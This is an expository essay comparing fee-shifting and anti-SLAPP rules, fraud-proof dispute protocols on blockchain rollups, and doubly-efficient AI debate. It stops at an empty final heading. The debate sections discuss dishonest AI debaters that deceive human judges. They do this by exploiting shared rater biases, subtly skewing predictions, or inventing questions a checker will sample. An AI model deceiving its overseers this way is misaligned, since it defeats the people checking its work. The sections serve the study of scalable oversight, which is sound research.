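A loser-pays rule is most frightening for people who have something to lose but can't afford two sets of lawyers. It can also let a rich party put more pressure on an opponent by spending more on its own lawyers. If a plaintiff spends $500,000 on a suit, a critic with a 90% chance of winning still has a 10% chance of having to pay that bill. Her expected cost from this risk alone is $50,000, more than the $39,000 for her own defense. If she can't survive a $500,000 loss, she may give in even though the odds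 favor her.

One solution is to shift fees in only one direction. California mostly does this in favor of defendants, who recover their fees if they win an anti-SLAPP motion but rarely have to pay the plaintiff's if the motion fails. American antitrust law favors plaintiffs. Since 1914, the Clayton Act has allowed a business harmed by an antitrust violation to recover three times its losses plus its lawyers' fees, while a defendant who wins has to pay its own. The rule helps small companies sue large ones, but critics argue that it also makes weak claims more valuable and pushes defendants to settle them.

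Suppose a company that claims $1 million in losses would receive $3 million if it won, and a trial would cost each side $400,000.

| Who pays the lawyers | Expected gain with a 13% chance of winning | Expected gain with an 80% chance | Plaintiff's loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own | –$10,000 | $2,000,000 | $400,000 |
| The loser pays both | –$306,000 | $2,240,000 | $800,000 |
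| Only a losing defendant pays both | $42,000 | $2,320,000 | $400,000 |

One-way fee shifting makes the weak claim worth bringing. Making the loser pay both sides' costs strongly discourages the weak claim and, on average, rewards the strong one. But it doubles the loss if the strong claim fails, and a company with $600,000 in assets might not accept a one in five chance of bankruptcy.

In this example, tripling the damages matters far more than shifting the fees. Without the tripling, the weak claim would lose money on average under all three rules. An argument against the antitrust rule therefore doesn't apply directly to anti-SLAPP laws, where a winning defendant usually recovers only the cost of the defense. The closest equivalent would be a defendant who files a weak motion because they have little to lose if it fails.

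### Keeping discovery in proportion

Anti-SLAPP laws protect only certain kinds of speech. A more general approach is to limit discovery in every case. Since 2015, Rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has required discovery to be "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges consider the amount at stake, the importance of the issues, each side's resources and access to the relevant information, how much the discovery would help, and whether its likely benefit justifies its cost.

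Rule 30 sets firmer limits. It allows each side ten depositions, each lasting at most one day of seven hours, unless the parties agree to more or the court allows it. Under this rule, the tobacco companies would have needed a judge's permission or the other side's consent for all but one of the 22 days they spent questioning Haines's expert.

Such limits can reduce an opponent's power to waste money, but they can also protect a side that is hiding something. If the court in *Cipollone* had limited each side's discovery costs to 10% of the eventual award, the plaintiffs would have had $40,000 to search the records of several large companies. The limit would have spared them many days of depositions, but it might also have kept them from finding their best evidence. This is why courts applying the rule consider who already has the information, and why a single spending cap for both sides would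 be a poor substitute.

Lawyers can also argue about what is proportionate. A judge has to decide how useful a document will be before the requesting side has seen it, and each dispute requires its own motions. A fixed limit on days or depositions is easier to enforce, but it will be too tight for some cases and too loose for others.

### Valid claims that early dismissal can reject

People who have really been defamed face the same problem if a court demands proof before discovery. An American politician or celebrity who sues for defamation has to show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The evidence may be in the publisher's emails. California's law lets the court order specific discovery to find it, but Advocate Magazine warns plaintiffs that the standard is hard to meet and they have little time to prepare their opposition.

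Even an accurate preliminary test can harm people with valid claims. Suppose judges hear 80 baseless claims and 20 valid ones, and dismiss 90% of the baseless claims and 10% of the valid ones. They spare 72 defendants the cost of a full defense, but they also dismiss two valid claims. If the judges become stricter and dismiss 95% of the baseless claims and 30% of the valid ones, they spare four more defendants that cost but dismiss four more valid claims.

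Two state supreme courts have struck down anti-SLAPP laws for giving judges too much power at this stage. Washington's court struck down the state's 2010 law in 2015 because it violated the right to a jury trial by letting judges decide disputed facts in cases that weren't frivolous. Minnesota's court struck down that state's first law in 2017 for violating the same right, according to News/Media Alliance's *Minnesota Adopts the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act as Anti-SLAPP Law*.

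Both states have since adopted versions of a model law, the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act, and in July 2026 Missouri became the 17th state to do so. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains that Washington's new law uses the existing standard for deciding a case without a trial, but lets the defendant invoke it before discovery instead of afterward. A judge can dismiss a claim that lacks evidence on an essential point, but has to leave genuine factual disputes to a jury.

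This protects more valid claims but makes the rule easier to evade. A plaintiff who can produce a plausible sworn statement, even a false one, may create a factual dispute that the judge can't resolve from the written filings. The case then moves to discovery, which the defendant has to pay for.

Wealthy defendants can also use the procedure to exhaust a plaintiff's resources. In some states, a defendant who loses the motion can appeal at once, and discovery stays suspended during the appeal. A large media company that has defamed someone could use this to delay the case for months and make the plaintiff pay for an appeal before seeing any of the company's documents. Courts can make the company pay for a motion made only to cause delay, but the plaintiff has to prove that purpose and keep funding the case until the company pays.

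## Blockchain dispute protocols: defending a correct result against a richer attacker

A plaintiff whose baseless suit is dismissed early can still file more. This problem is worse on a blockchain, because an attacker can open thousands of disputes under different names and may gain billions of dollars if the defenders run out of money. But the judge is much more reliable than a court. These disputes are about the result of a computation, so the honest side can work out the right answer, and the judge is a program that only has to check one small step. Unless the software has a bug, an honest side that follows the rules can lose only by running out of resources or missing a deadline.

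### Accepting results without checking them

A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together without trusting each other. Ethereum, one of the largest, also runs programs, but its capacity is small because every computer repeats every calculation. An optimistic rollup moves most of the work to a separate network, which posts its results to Ethereum. Ethereum accepts each result unless someone disputes it before a deadline. The three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held more than $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025).

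On Arbitrum One, Arbitrum's main network, someone posts a result about once an hour, and anyone then has about seven days to dispute it. People moving their money back to Ethereum have to wait until this period ends. If Ethereum accepted a false result in which an attacker owned everyone's deposits, the attacker could withdraw them.

Whoever posts a result also has to post a bond, which they forfeit if the result turns out to be false. The honest side gets its bond back and can recover its costs from the attacker's bonds, but it needs the money up front, as with fee shifting in court.

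To steal the deposits, an attacker might spend almost as much as they are worth. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post by a contributor to the rollup project Cartesi, argues that defenders can't match that spending, because a defender who wins gets none of the deposits. According to Arbitrum's documentation, however, the honest side includes everyone with money on the network, all of whom would lose from a successful theft. Depositors as a group have good reason to pay for a defense, but each would rather someone else paid, and they have only days to organize.

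Most research on these disputes comes from two competitors, Offchain Labs and Cartesi. Researchers at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, designed the BoLD protocol, and researchers at Cartesi designed Dave. Each group has an interest in its own protocol looking better in the comparisons it publishes.

### Finding one wrong step

These protocols use a method called refereed delegation. A referee with little computing power relies on stronger parties to do a long computation, and settles any disagreement by checking one step. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed the version that most rollups build on, and *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes it in detail.

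Suppose Daria claims to know the result of a computation with 1,024 steps, and Charlie disagrees:

1. Daria and Charlie agree on the computer's starting state, meaning the full contents of its memory. Each posts a hash, a short fingerprint, of the final state. The two hashes differ.
2. Daria posts a hash of the state after step 512.
3. Charlie compares it with the state he computed himself. If the hashes match, Daria's error comes later. If they differ, it comes earlier. He disputes that half.
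4. They repeat this until they agree on the state before one step but not on the state after it, which takes ten rounds.
5. One of them sends the referee the few pieces of memory that this step uses, with a proof that they match the agreed hash. The referee carries out the step and rules.

This is called bisection. A computation with a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds, and the referee still carries out only one step.

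The honest side used the same kind of halving against obfuscated arguments, but it had to guess which half contained the error. Charlie has run the computation, so he knows the correct state at every midpoint and doesn't have to guess. His expenses are running the computation and the fee for posting each move.

Daria could still stall by refusing to move, so each side has a clock, as in chess, and loses when its time runs out. Each side gets about a week because an attacker might be able to keep the honest side's moves off Ethereum, and designers usually assume this could last up to a week before Ethereum's users stepped in. One dispute can therefore take about two weeks.

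### Many false claims at once

If anyone can take part, an attacker can mount a Sybil attack, posing as many participants who all make false claims. Canetti and coauthors proposed two ways to handle disputes with many participants. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) explain in *Dave* why neither can cope with such an attack. In one, the referee eliminates one dishonest participant per round, so the attacker can delay the result for as long as it can afford new participants. In the other, the honest side fights everyone at once, which ends the dispute quickly, but the cost grows with the number of opponents.

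In the original method, honest participants can't unite behind one correct claim, because an attacker can post the correct result and then lose on purpose by giving a wrong midpoint. Each participant therefore has to defend their own claim.

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker could have delayed withdrawals under Arbitrum's first protocol, which let each participant fight only one dispute at a time. One of the attacker's accounts posts a false result and the others post the correct one. The others then deliberately lose to the first, one after another, as slowly as the time limits allow. With N accounts, each posting a bond, the attacker could delay withdrawals by about 2N weeks, or about 20 weeks with ten accounts. To prevent this, Arbitrum allowed only approved participants.

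### Committing to the whole computation

BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay) replaced that protocol. Participants must commit to every state the computation passed through, as well as its result. They hash each state and combine the hashes in pairs until one is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets anyone prove that a state belongs to the history behind the final hash. Every midpoint must come with such a proof, so an attacker who commits to the correct history can't later give a wrong midpoint.

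The dispute is then between histories rather than people. If Alice posts the correct history and goes offline, Charlie can keep defending it, and neither has to trust the other. The honest side needs only one bond for the main claim, no matter how many people help. Cartesi's researchers had published the same idea in 2022, and the two groups appear to have developed it independently.

BoLD handles all the false claims at once. Each claim, and each smaller claim that bisection produces, has a timer that runs while no rival claim contradicts it. A claim wins once its timer reaches about seven days. The honest side answers each false claim quickly, which stops that claim's timer. Someone who starts a dispute at the last moment can delay a withdrawal to 14 days, but posting more false claims doesn't delay it further.

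However, the honest side may have to fight a separate dispute over every false claim. The size of the bond determines how many false claims the attacker can afford.

### How large should the bond be?

Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, calculates the best bond for single-level BoLD, the simplest version of the protocol. Shoup is one of BoLD's designers. Let T be the attacker's budget, B the bond, and P what the honest side pays to fight one dispute. The attacker can afford T/B false claims. The honest side has to fight each of them and post one bond of its own, so its burden C is at most

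C ≤ (T/B)P + B

A larger bond means fewer disputes, but the honest side also has to post it. The two terms on the right always multiply to TP, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The best bond therefore satisfies (T/B)P = B, which gives

B = √(TP) and C = 2√(TP)

Shoup estimates that one dispute takes 26 bisections at 500,000 gas each, plus 300,000 gas for the final check. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. At a fairly high price for gas, this comes to about 1.3 ETH, where ETH is Ethereum's currency. For an attacker with 3 million ETH, or $6 billion at the exchange rate Shoup uses, different bonds give these results:

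| Bond (ETH) | False claims the attacker can afford | Cost of fighting them (ETH) | Honest side needs in total (ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 39,000 | 39,100 |
| 1,975 | 1,519 | 1,975 | 3,950 |
| 20,000 | 150 | 195 | 20,195 |

With the best bond, the honest side can withstand a $6 billion attack with about $8 million.

To choose this bond, though, the designers have to know the attacker's budget in advance. Once they fix the bond, the amount of ETH the honest side needs grows linearly with the attacker's budget. If the attacker turned out to have 30 million ETH, the honest side would need about 21,700 ETH with a bond of 1,975 ETH, compared with 12,500 ETH with the best bond for that budget.

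A rising bond solves this problem. The first claim requires a bond of P, the second 2P, the third 3P and so on, much like the rising prices that servers can charge for junk requests. An attacker who posts N false claims then pays about N²P/2. In the worst case the honest side posts its claim last, so it needs about NP for its bond and another NP for the disputes. Against an attacker with a budget of T, the honest side needs 2√(2TP) in total, or about 5,600 ETH if the attacker has 3 million ETH. This is 41% more than with the best fixed bond, but nobody has to guess the attacker's budget, and when there is no dispute the bond is only 1.3 ETH.

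### Why multi-level BoLD costs more

Single-level BoLD requires a hash of the state after every step, and a dispute on Arbitrum can cover up to 2⁶⁹ steps, which is far too many to hash. Offchain Labs therefore planned to launch BoLD with three levels. The parties first compare states that are many steps apart. Once they find the stretch where they disagree, they start a new dispute over it with states closer together, and then do the same once more. Arbitrum's documentation compares this to looking for a difference between two sticks in centimeters, then millimeters, then smaller units.

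Opening a dispute at each level requires another bond, because otherwise the attacker could open disputes almost for free. But the honest side has to post these bonds too. If the attacker makes 1,000 false claims at the top level, the honest side may need to post 1,000 bonds at the next level.

Arbitrum recommends bonds of 3,600 ETH at the top level, 555 ETH at the middle level and 79 ETH at the lowest. An attacker who makes 1,000 false claims at the top level has to put up 3.6 million ETH. The honest side needs one top bond and 1,000 middle bonds, or about 559,000 ETH, plus fees. Arbitrum estimates, assuming very high gas prices, that the honest side needs $1 for every $6.46 the attacker spends. The amount the honest side needs therefore grows in proportion to the attacker's spending rather than with its square root.

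A higher ratio of the attacker's spending to the honest side's would require much larger bonds, because each level's bond has to be a multiple of the one below. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* gives an example in which the computing and fees for one dispute cost $1,000. To guarantee a ratio of 10 to 1, the lowest bond has to be $10,000, the next $100,000 and the top one $1 million. For a ratio of 100 to 1, the top bond would be $1 billion. Arbitrum calculates that a ratio of 1,000 to 1 would require a bond of 1 million ETH, then worth $2.56 billion.

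Few individuals can post even 3,600 ETH, so Arbitrum lets people pool their money in a program that posts the bond for them, which means they don't have to trust each other. But pooling doesn't reduce the total, so against an attacker with 3 million ETH, the honest side would still need to raise about 465,000 ETH, or more than $900 million, within days.

### Exhausting computers and block space

The honest side can run short of computing power as well as money for bonds, because it has to run real computations to answer false claims, while an attacker can make up hashes without running anything. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* also points out that thousands of disputes could fill Ethereum's blocks and drive up the fees the honest side pays. An attacker can avoid some of these fees by making its moves in bulk or by working with someone who assembles blocks.

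Larger bonds make both tactics more expensive, since each false claim puts more of the attacker's money at risk. They also exclude a larger number of honest people.

### Optimism's fault proofs

In Optimism's dispute system, participants don't commit to the whole history. Anyone can answer any claim by posting another claim, and every claim needs a bond, including those that bisect a larger one. A claim stands if every answer to it fails, and fails otherwise. The honest side has to make sure the correct result stands and every false one fails.

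An attacker can keep posting new false results and false answers to the correct one. The honest side must answer each with its own bond, so it has no real cost advantage. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* argues that no choice of bonds can fix this, and that an attacker who wins would probably also collect the honest side's bonds.

Nehab and colleagues report that the honest side needs at least 13.4% of what the attacker is willing to lose under multi-level BoLD, and 51% under Optimism's system. They cite *Fraud proofs war*, a 2024 talk by Donno, a researcher at L2BEAT, which tracks rollups. But these percentages appear to be shares of the two sides' combined spending. If the honest side spends $1 for every $6.46 the attacker spends, it accounts for 13.4% of the total but spends 15.5% as much as the attacker.

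Read the same way, 51% means the honest side has to spend slightly more than the attacker. That fits an estimate in *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a post by Dave's designers, that a 1 million ETH attack on Optimism's system would cost the honest side 1 million ETH.

### Tournaments between claims

Permissionless Refereed Tournaments, a 2022 protocol from Cartesi's researchers, puts all the claims into a knockout tournament so that the honest side doesn't have to dispute every false one. Because the false claims all differ, the attacker's claims are also matched against each other, and half of the remaining claims drop out in each round. Each claim must commit to the whole history of the computation, because otherwise the attacker could post the correct result and lose on purpose to eliminate it.

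The next table compares a tournament with the two older methods, assuming each dispute takes one week and costs the honest side 1.3 ETH.

| False claims | One at a time | All at once | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 weeks | 1 week, 10 ETH | 4 weeks, 5 ETH |
| 1,000 | 19 years | 1 week, 1,300 ETH | 10 weeks, 13 ETH |
| 1,000,000 | 19,000 years | 1 week, 1.3 million ETH | 20 weeks, 26 ETH |

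The tournament's cost grows with the logarithm of the number of false claims, so exhausting the honest side is practically impossible. But five months is a long time to wait for a withdrawal. Splitting the dispute into levels makes the delay much longer, because each match can require its own tournament. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims per tournament could delay a two-level version by 16 weeks, and four could delay a three-level version by 27 weeks. Either attack would require fewer than 80 bonds.

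### Dave

The tournament is slow because each match has to allow for a week of blocked moves, although the attacker can block moves for only about a week in total. Dave spreads that one week over the whole dispute:

1. In each round, the protocol sorts the claims into small groups. In a group of four, each claim plays three matches at the same time.
2. Each side gets an hour to make its moves and eight extra hours in case the attacker blocks them. A round therefore lasts at most 18 hours.
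3. A claim that doesn't win its group gets a mark against it but stays in the dispute, because the attacker may have blocked its moves.
4. A claim with 21 marks is out. Blocking the correct claim for eight hours in each of 21 rounds would take a full week, which is more than the attacker is assumed to manage.
5. Each new round groups claims with similar numbers of marks. Otherwise the attacker could sacrifice half of its claims to keep the other half free of marks.

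Nehab and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of claims. They recommend a bond of 3 ETH, so a million false claims would cost the attacker 3 million ETH. The honest side would need 3 ETH for its bond and about 7 ETH for fees. The dispute would last about 35 days if the attacker didn't block any moves, and 50 days if it blocked them for its full week. Even with more than 4 billion false claims, the dispute would last less than 60 days.

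Their comparison of four protocols under a 3 million ETH attack gives these estimates:

| Protocol | Honest side's bond (ETH) | Other costs (ETH) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-level BoLD | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |
| Single-level BoLD | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| Single-level tournament | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |

Nehab and colleagues' total for single-level BoLD, 4,000 ETH, is almost the same as Shoup's, so the two groups roughly agree on what that protocol costs. They disagree mainly about whether cost or delay matters more. Nehab and colleagues also object that an honest side fighting more than a thousand disputes at once would need extraordinary computing power, whereas in Dave it never fights more than three at once.

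One of Dave's designers, replying to a reader who suggested enlarging the groups to 50, estimated that this would cut the dispute's delay by a factor of about 5.6 but might require 50 graphics processors instead of one.

### The price of delay

Shoup objects that Dave's designers compared it with multi-level BoLD in their post. Single-level BoLD is the fairer comparison because, like Dave, it uses a cryptographic proof to check the last disputed stretch of the computation. It costs more than Dave, but unless an attacker can block moves, it finishes within the usual seven days plus a few hours for making the moves.

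In Dave, a single false claim lengthens the dispute from seven days to 8.75, because the attacker can let its clock run down in 21 rounds of ten hours each. Eight false claims lengthen it to 12 days. With a bond of 3 ETH, the attacker can cause the 1.75-day delay for about $6,000.

The harm to users depends on how much money they are trying to withdraw. Shoup values the delay at 5% interest a year:

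| Money waiting to leave Arbitrum One | Cost of the delay to users |
|---|---|
| Average withdrawals, 270 ETH an hour | 1.4 ETH |
| One large withdrawal of 100,000 ETH | 24 ETH |
| Everyone's ETH at once, about 1 million | about 240 ETH |

A 3 ETH bond more than covers the average cost of a delay to users, but falls far short of the cost when everyone wants to withdraw at once. Arbitrum chose its much larger bond for such a rush, calculating that delaying $3.4 billion by a week at 5% interest costs users about $3.27 million.

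In the discussion below the post, Shoup added that people might avoid large withdrawals if they knew how cheaply an attacker could delay them, and conceded that some costs of delay are hard to measure. A reader replied that an attacker gains little directly from a delay, and was unsure how far designers should go to prepare for the worst case. A bond between 3 and 240 ETH might be reasonable for Dave, though at 240 ETH Dave would lose much of its appeal to people with little money.

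### Proving the result only when someone disputes it

A validity proof, often called a ZK proof, is a short cryptographic proof that a computation is correct. Ethereum can check one easily, but producing it takes far more work than the computation itself. Nehab and colleagues concluded in 2024 that proving whole computations this way took too much work, and used validity proofs only for the last step of a dispute.

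Prices have fallen since then. Shoup uses figures for April 2025 to estimate that proving an hour of Arbitrum One's activity would cost about $150. Arbitrum's programs can do more computation per unit of gas than Ethereum's, so Shoup multiplies the estimate by ten for safety. The total, including the fee for checking the proof, is about 0.8 ETH, or $1,600.

The honest side can then stop fighting individual disputes once they become more expensive than proving the whole result. Shoup combines this with a cheaper form of bisection that costs 0.08 ETH per dispute:

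1. If there are only a few false claims, the honest side fights them one by one.
2. With about ten false claims, it has spent 0.8 ETH on disputes. It then spends another 0.8 ETH on a proof of the whole result, which defeats all the remaining claims.
3. Adding a bond of 0.16 ETH, it never needs more than about 1.8 ETH.

This is an absolute burden bound. The honest side needs the same 1.8 ETH whether the attacker has 3 million ETH or 3 billion. A rollup could also skip bisection and require a proof whenever someone disputes a result. That is simpler but needs a larger bond, about 0.8 ETH, to cover the cost of the proof.

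A rollup could avoid the seven-day wait by proving every result, whether or not anyone disputes it. By Shoup's estimate this could cost $14 million a year, while keeping a bond of 0.16 ETH on deposit costs about $16 a year in lost interest. The software that produces or checks the proofs could also contain errors, and the seven-day wait gives a group of trusted people time to step in.

Cartesi's researchers are less optimistic about this approach. In *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man*, Coutinho and Teixeira (2025) reviewed Kailua and OP Succinct Lite, two existing systems that settle a dispute with a proof instead of bisection. According to Cartesi's *Fraud proofs*, they concluded that such systems remain vulnerable to Sybil attacks and resource exhaustion.

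Shoup's calculation is about a different design, so that doesn't refute it, but his limit does depend on one proof defeating every false claim. If each false claim required its own proof, 1,000 of them would cost the honest side 800 ETH. The honest side also has to produce the proof in time. Different people can prove different parts of the result and combine their proofs, but they would have to organize this during an attack.

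### Repaying the honest side between rounds

Bitcoin's programming language is too limited for most of these protocols. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes a protocol designed for Bitcoin, in which the honest side defends a correct claim against many challengers. It might start with one dispute, then open two, then four, and so on. At that rate, ten rounds are enough to handle 1,000 challengers.

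After each round, the winner receives the losers' money and uses it to pay for the next round. The honest side therefore needs only enough money for its first bonds, however many challengers there are.

### Bribing people to block the defender's moves

An attacker can also try to make the honest side miss its deadline. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and whoever assembles the block chooses which transactions to include. The attacker can bribe the assembler to leave out the honest side's move by offering more than the tip the honest side offers for including it.

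Berger and colleagues model this as a bidding game. The honest side has a budget D and has to get N moves into R blocks, with at most one move per block. The attacker has a budget A and sees each tip before deciding whether to match it. Whoever wins a block pays their own bid. They prove that the attacker can guarantee a win if and only if

A ≥ D × (R − N + 1)/N

To prove this, suppose the honest side offers a tip of D/N in every block. To stop it from completing N moves, the attacker has to win R − N + 1 blocks and pay at least D/N for each, so an attacker who can't afford this loses. An attacker who can afford it wins by matching every tip up to D/N and letting any larger tip through. The honest side can't pay more than D/N a total of N times, so it runs out of money before it completes its moves.

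For example, if the honest side has $100 and needs to make two moves in ten blocks, it offers $50 for each move. The attacker has to keep those moves out of nine of the ten blocks, which costs $450.

In BoLD, the honest side has to make at most about 60 moves, and a week contains about 50,000 blocks, so the attacker needs about 832 times the honest side's budget. According to a forum post on the paper, also titled *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, the honest side needs about $12 million to withstand an attacker with $10 billion. About 2% of the people who assemble blocks use standard software that picks the transactions offering the highest fees. To block a move in one of their blocks, the attacker must fill nearly the whole block at a higher price, which costs about 60 times as much. Accounting for these blocks lowers the honest side's requirement to $5.6 million. Letting about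 20 people add transactions to each block, as in a proposed change to Ethereum, would lower it to less than $1 million.

Bribery is so expensive because withdrawals take a week. If the wait were one day, it would span only 7,200 blocks, and the honest side would need about $84 million instead of $12 million.

With multi-level BoLD, false claims exhaust the honest side more effectively than bribes do. At Arbitrum's ratio of 6.46 to 1, an attacker who puts $10 billion into false claims forces the honest side to raise about $1.5 billion. An attacker could also combine the two methods, a case Berger and colleagues don't model.

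### Which protocols are in use

Offchain Labs launched BoLD on Ethereum on 12 February 2025. Also in 2025, one of Dave's designers said the protocol had no complete implementation yet, so its costs are estimates.

Coutinho and Teixeira report that by September 2025, the rollups Eclipse, BOB, SOON and MegaETH had adopted proof-based disputes and Arbitrum had shown interest. According to a comment on Shoup's post, BOB's main network uses the Kailua protocol.

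The costs of attack and defense in all these comparisons are calculated. Neither Offchain Labs' researchers nor Cartesi's base them on a real attempt to exhaust a rollup's defenders. The calculations are fairly reliable for bonds and numbers of moves, which the rules fix, but less reliable for gas prices during an attack. They can't show whether depositors would pool hundreds of thousands of ETH within a week.

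## Doubly-efficient debate: writing the whole argument out

The honest side of a rollup dispute can find any error by running the same computation and comparing the results. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives an honest AI debater the same advantage on questions that depend on human judgment. One debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is called doubly efficient because both the judge and the honest debater need only limited computation.

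### The protocol

The debaters start from a fixed procedure for answering a yes-or-no question. A computer could carry out some of its steps, while others require a person's opinion. Alice says the procedure leads to "yes", and Bob disagrees.

1. Alice writes a transcript of the whole procedure, with the result of every step. Where a step calls for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
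2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier results that this step relies on.
3. The judge reads that step and those earlier results. She does the calculation or gives her opinion, whichever the step requires. If Alice got the step right, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

If Alice's answer is false, her transcript must contain at least one wrong step, because correct steps would have led to the correct answer. Bob can find one by carrying out the procedure himself. If Alice's answer is true and she has followed the procedure, there is no wrong step for Bob to point out.

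Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a plan for reviewing studies on caffeine and learning. The researcher finds the existing studies, drops those with clear methodological flaws, keeps only randomized trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combines their results with a statistical model. Suppose the search finds 300 studies. Alice writes down her decision on each one, with the passages that support it, and then every line of the statistical analysis. If she has dropped a sound study because it found no benefit, Bob can point to that decision, and the judge then assesses one study instead of 300.

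### What the honest side has to spend

For a procedure with T steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater needs computing time on the order of T log T and that the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. In the version above, the judge makes at most one judgment.

The logarithm comes from keeping track of positions in the transcript, since specifying a step's position takes about log₂ T bits. For a procedure with a million steps, log₂ T is about 20. Ignoring constant factors, the honest side therefore does at most 20 times as much computation as it would need to carry out the procedure without a debate.

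This absolute limit on the burden protects the honest debater, whether that is Alice or Bob. An attacker with a thousand times as many computers can't make the transcript any longer, because the procedure fixes its length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version that uses bisection, as rollups do. At each midpoint, Alice states the full contents of the computer's memory instead of the short hash that rollups use. The judge has to read those contents in every round, about 20 times for a million steps. Letting the judge look up single entries in a finished transcript avoids this.

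The researcher could also leave the plan to Alice and ask only whether caffeine helps. Alice then has to propose a plan, justify it step by step and carry it out. In this version, the theorem limits the work needed to defend the plan but not the work needed to find it. Bob only has to find a flaw in what Alice proposes, so he doesn't need a better plan. The rules must limit the plan's length, because otherwise a dishonest Alice could exhaust Bob with an enormous one.

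### Why obfuscated arguments fail

An obfuscated argument depends on claims that neither side can settle. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice can't rely on such a claim, because she has to break her argument down into steps that a person can judge or a computer can carry out. For example, to defend the claim that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out its possible factors, she would have to write out more divisions than any computer could perform. If she finishes a transcript, Bob can check all of it.

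This assumes that the debaters can predict the judge's opinion on every question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may overestimate what AI systems can do, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

Even a small error rate could bring back the problem of guessing. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and Bob predicts the judge's opinions with 99% accuracy. He will suspect about ten correct steps along with the wrong one. If he can't tell which suspicion is strongest, he will name the real error about one time in ten. An honest Alice with the same accuracy would make about ten mistakes in her transcript, and Bob could win by naming any of them, even one that had no effect on her answer.

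### When people disagree

People disagree about the answers to many questions. One reader may see a clear flaw in a study where another sees a reasonable compromise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the protocol to noisy judgments, treating each judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person.

Alice now predicts the share of people who would answer "yes" to a question. For example, she might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a study. If Bob objects, human raters answer the question, and Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to 75%.

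If Bob doesn't object, the debaters draw a definite answer at random, with a 75% chance of "yes", so that the procedure can continue. To prevent either debater from rigging the draw, each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the result is 0.33, which is below 0.75, so the answer is "yes". The result is random as long as at least one debater chooses honestly.

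A dishonest Alice can still shift each prediction by an amount too small for anyone to detect. In some procedures these small shifts can add up to a wrong answer, so the theorem covers only procedures that limit their combined effect. If the probability of a "yes" changes by at most δ on every judgment, the probability that the whole procedure ends in "yes" must change by less than K × δ. The smaller K is, the less the outcome depends on any single judgment.

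Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The expected share of "yes" answers changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if the researcher wants to know whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, the errors change the result 43% of the time, so K is more than 400 for that question.

An argument in which every step is necessary has the same weakness. A 1,000-step argument always passes if people are certain to accept each step, but it passes only 37% of the time if they accept each step 99.9% of the time. K can therefore be almost as large as the number of steps.

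### What noise costs

The number of human judgments grows with K², because measuring a share ten times as precisely takes a hundred times as many raters. The honest debater's computation also grows, to the order of K² × T log T. The protocol saves the judge substantial work only if K is well below the square root of T, or well below 100 for a procedure with 10,000 steps.

A constant number of judgments can still be very large. When Bob objects to a prediction about human opinion, the published protocol has the judge collect 192 × d² × ln 100 answers, where d = 150 × K. Even for K = 1, this comes to about 20 million answers. The honest debater has to simulate more than that for each step. With 1,000 such steps, it would need about 50 million per step, or 50 billion in total.

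These constants make the proof work and aren't recommended for practice. The researchers' computer-checked proof of the theorem uses different constants. A less demanding test would need far fewer people, since about 300 are enough to estimate a 75% share to within five percentage points. Still, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a debater with a realistic budget will have enough resources to take part.

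The honest side also wins less reliably. An honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time, and a dishonest one at most 40%. To reach 99% reliability, the two sides would have to hold about 130 debates, doing the full work each time, and take the majority verdict.

Adding more raters doesn't help if people tend to make the same mistake. Since one disputed step decides the debate, a dishonest Bob may need only one question that most people get wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such biases as a subject for future work. A debater who exploits them wins by deception rather than exhaustion, so a bound on the honest side's burden doesn't protect against this.

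### Can a judge do without the second debater?

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful. They show that a judge can sometimes check a single AI instead. One of their methods works when the result is robust to a small fraction of wrong human judgments.

The judge can then rely on random spot checks, as with any robust argument. But later questions can depend on earlier answers, so the AI could invent convenient questions once it knows which ones the judge will check. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the AI commit to its questions and answers in advance, using checksums (short codes computed from the full record).

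With only one AI, there is no opponent to exhaust, but that AI still has to carry out the whole computation. No method of this kind works for every problem. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that if the result depends on every judgment being right, the judge may have to check them all.

In that case, a second debater helps if human judgments are predictable. If a transcript has a million steps and one is wrong, a few dozen random checks will almost certainly miss it, while an honest Bob can read through the transcript and find the error. The objection about equal ability is also weaker against doubly-efficient debate than against earlier versions, because the honest debater must be able to carry out the whole procedure but doesn't have to match its opponent's ability.

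### The cost of a complete argument

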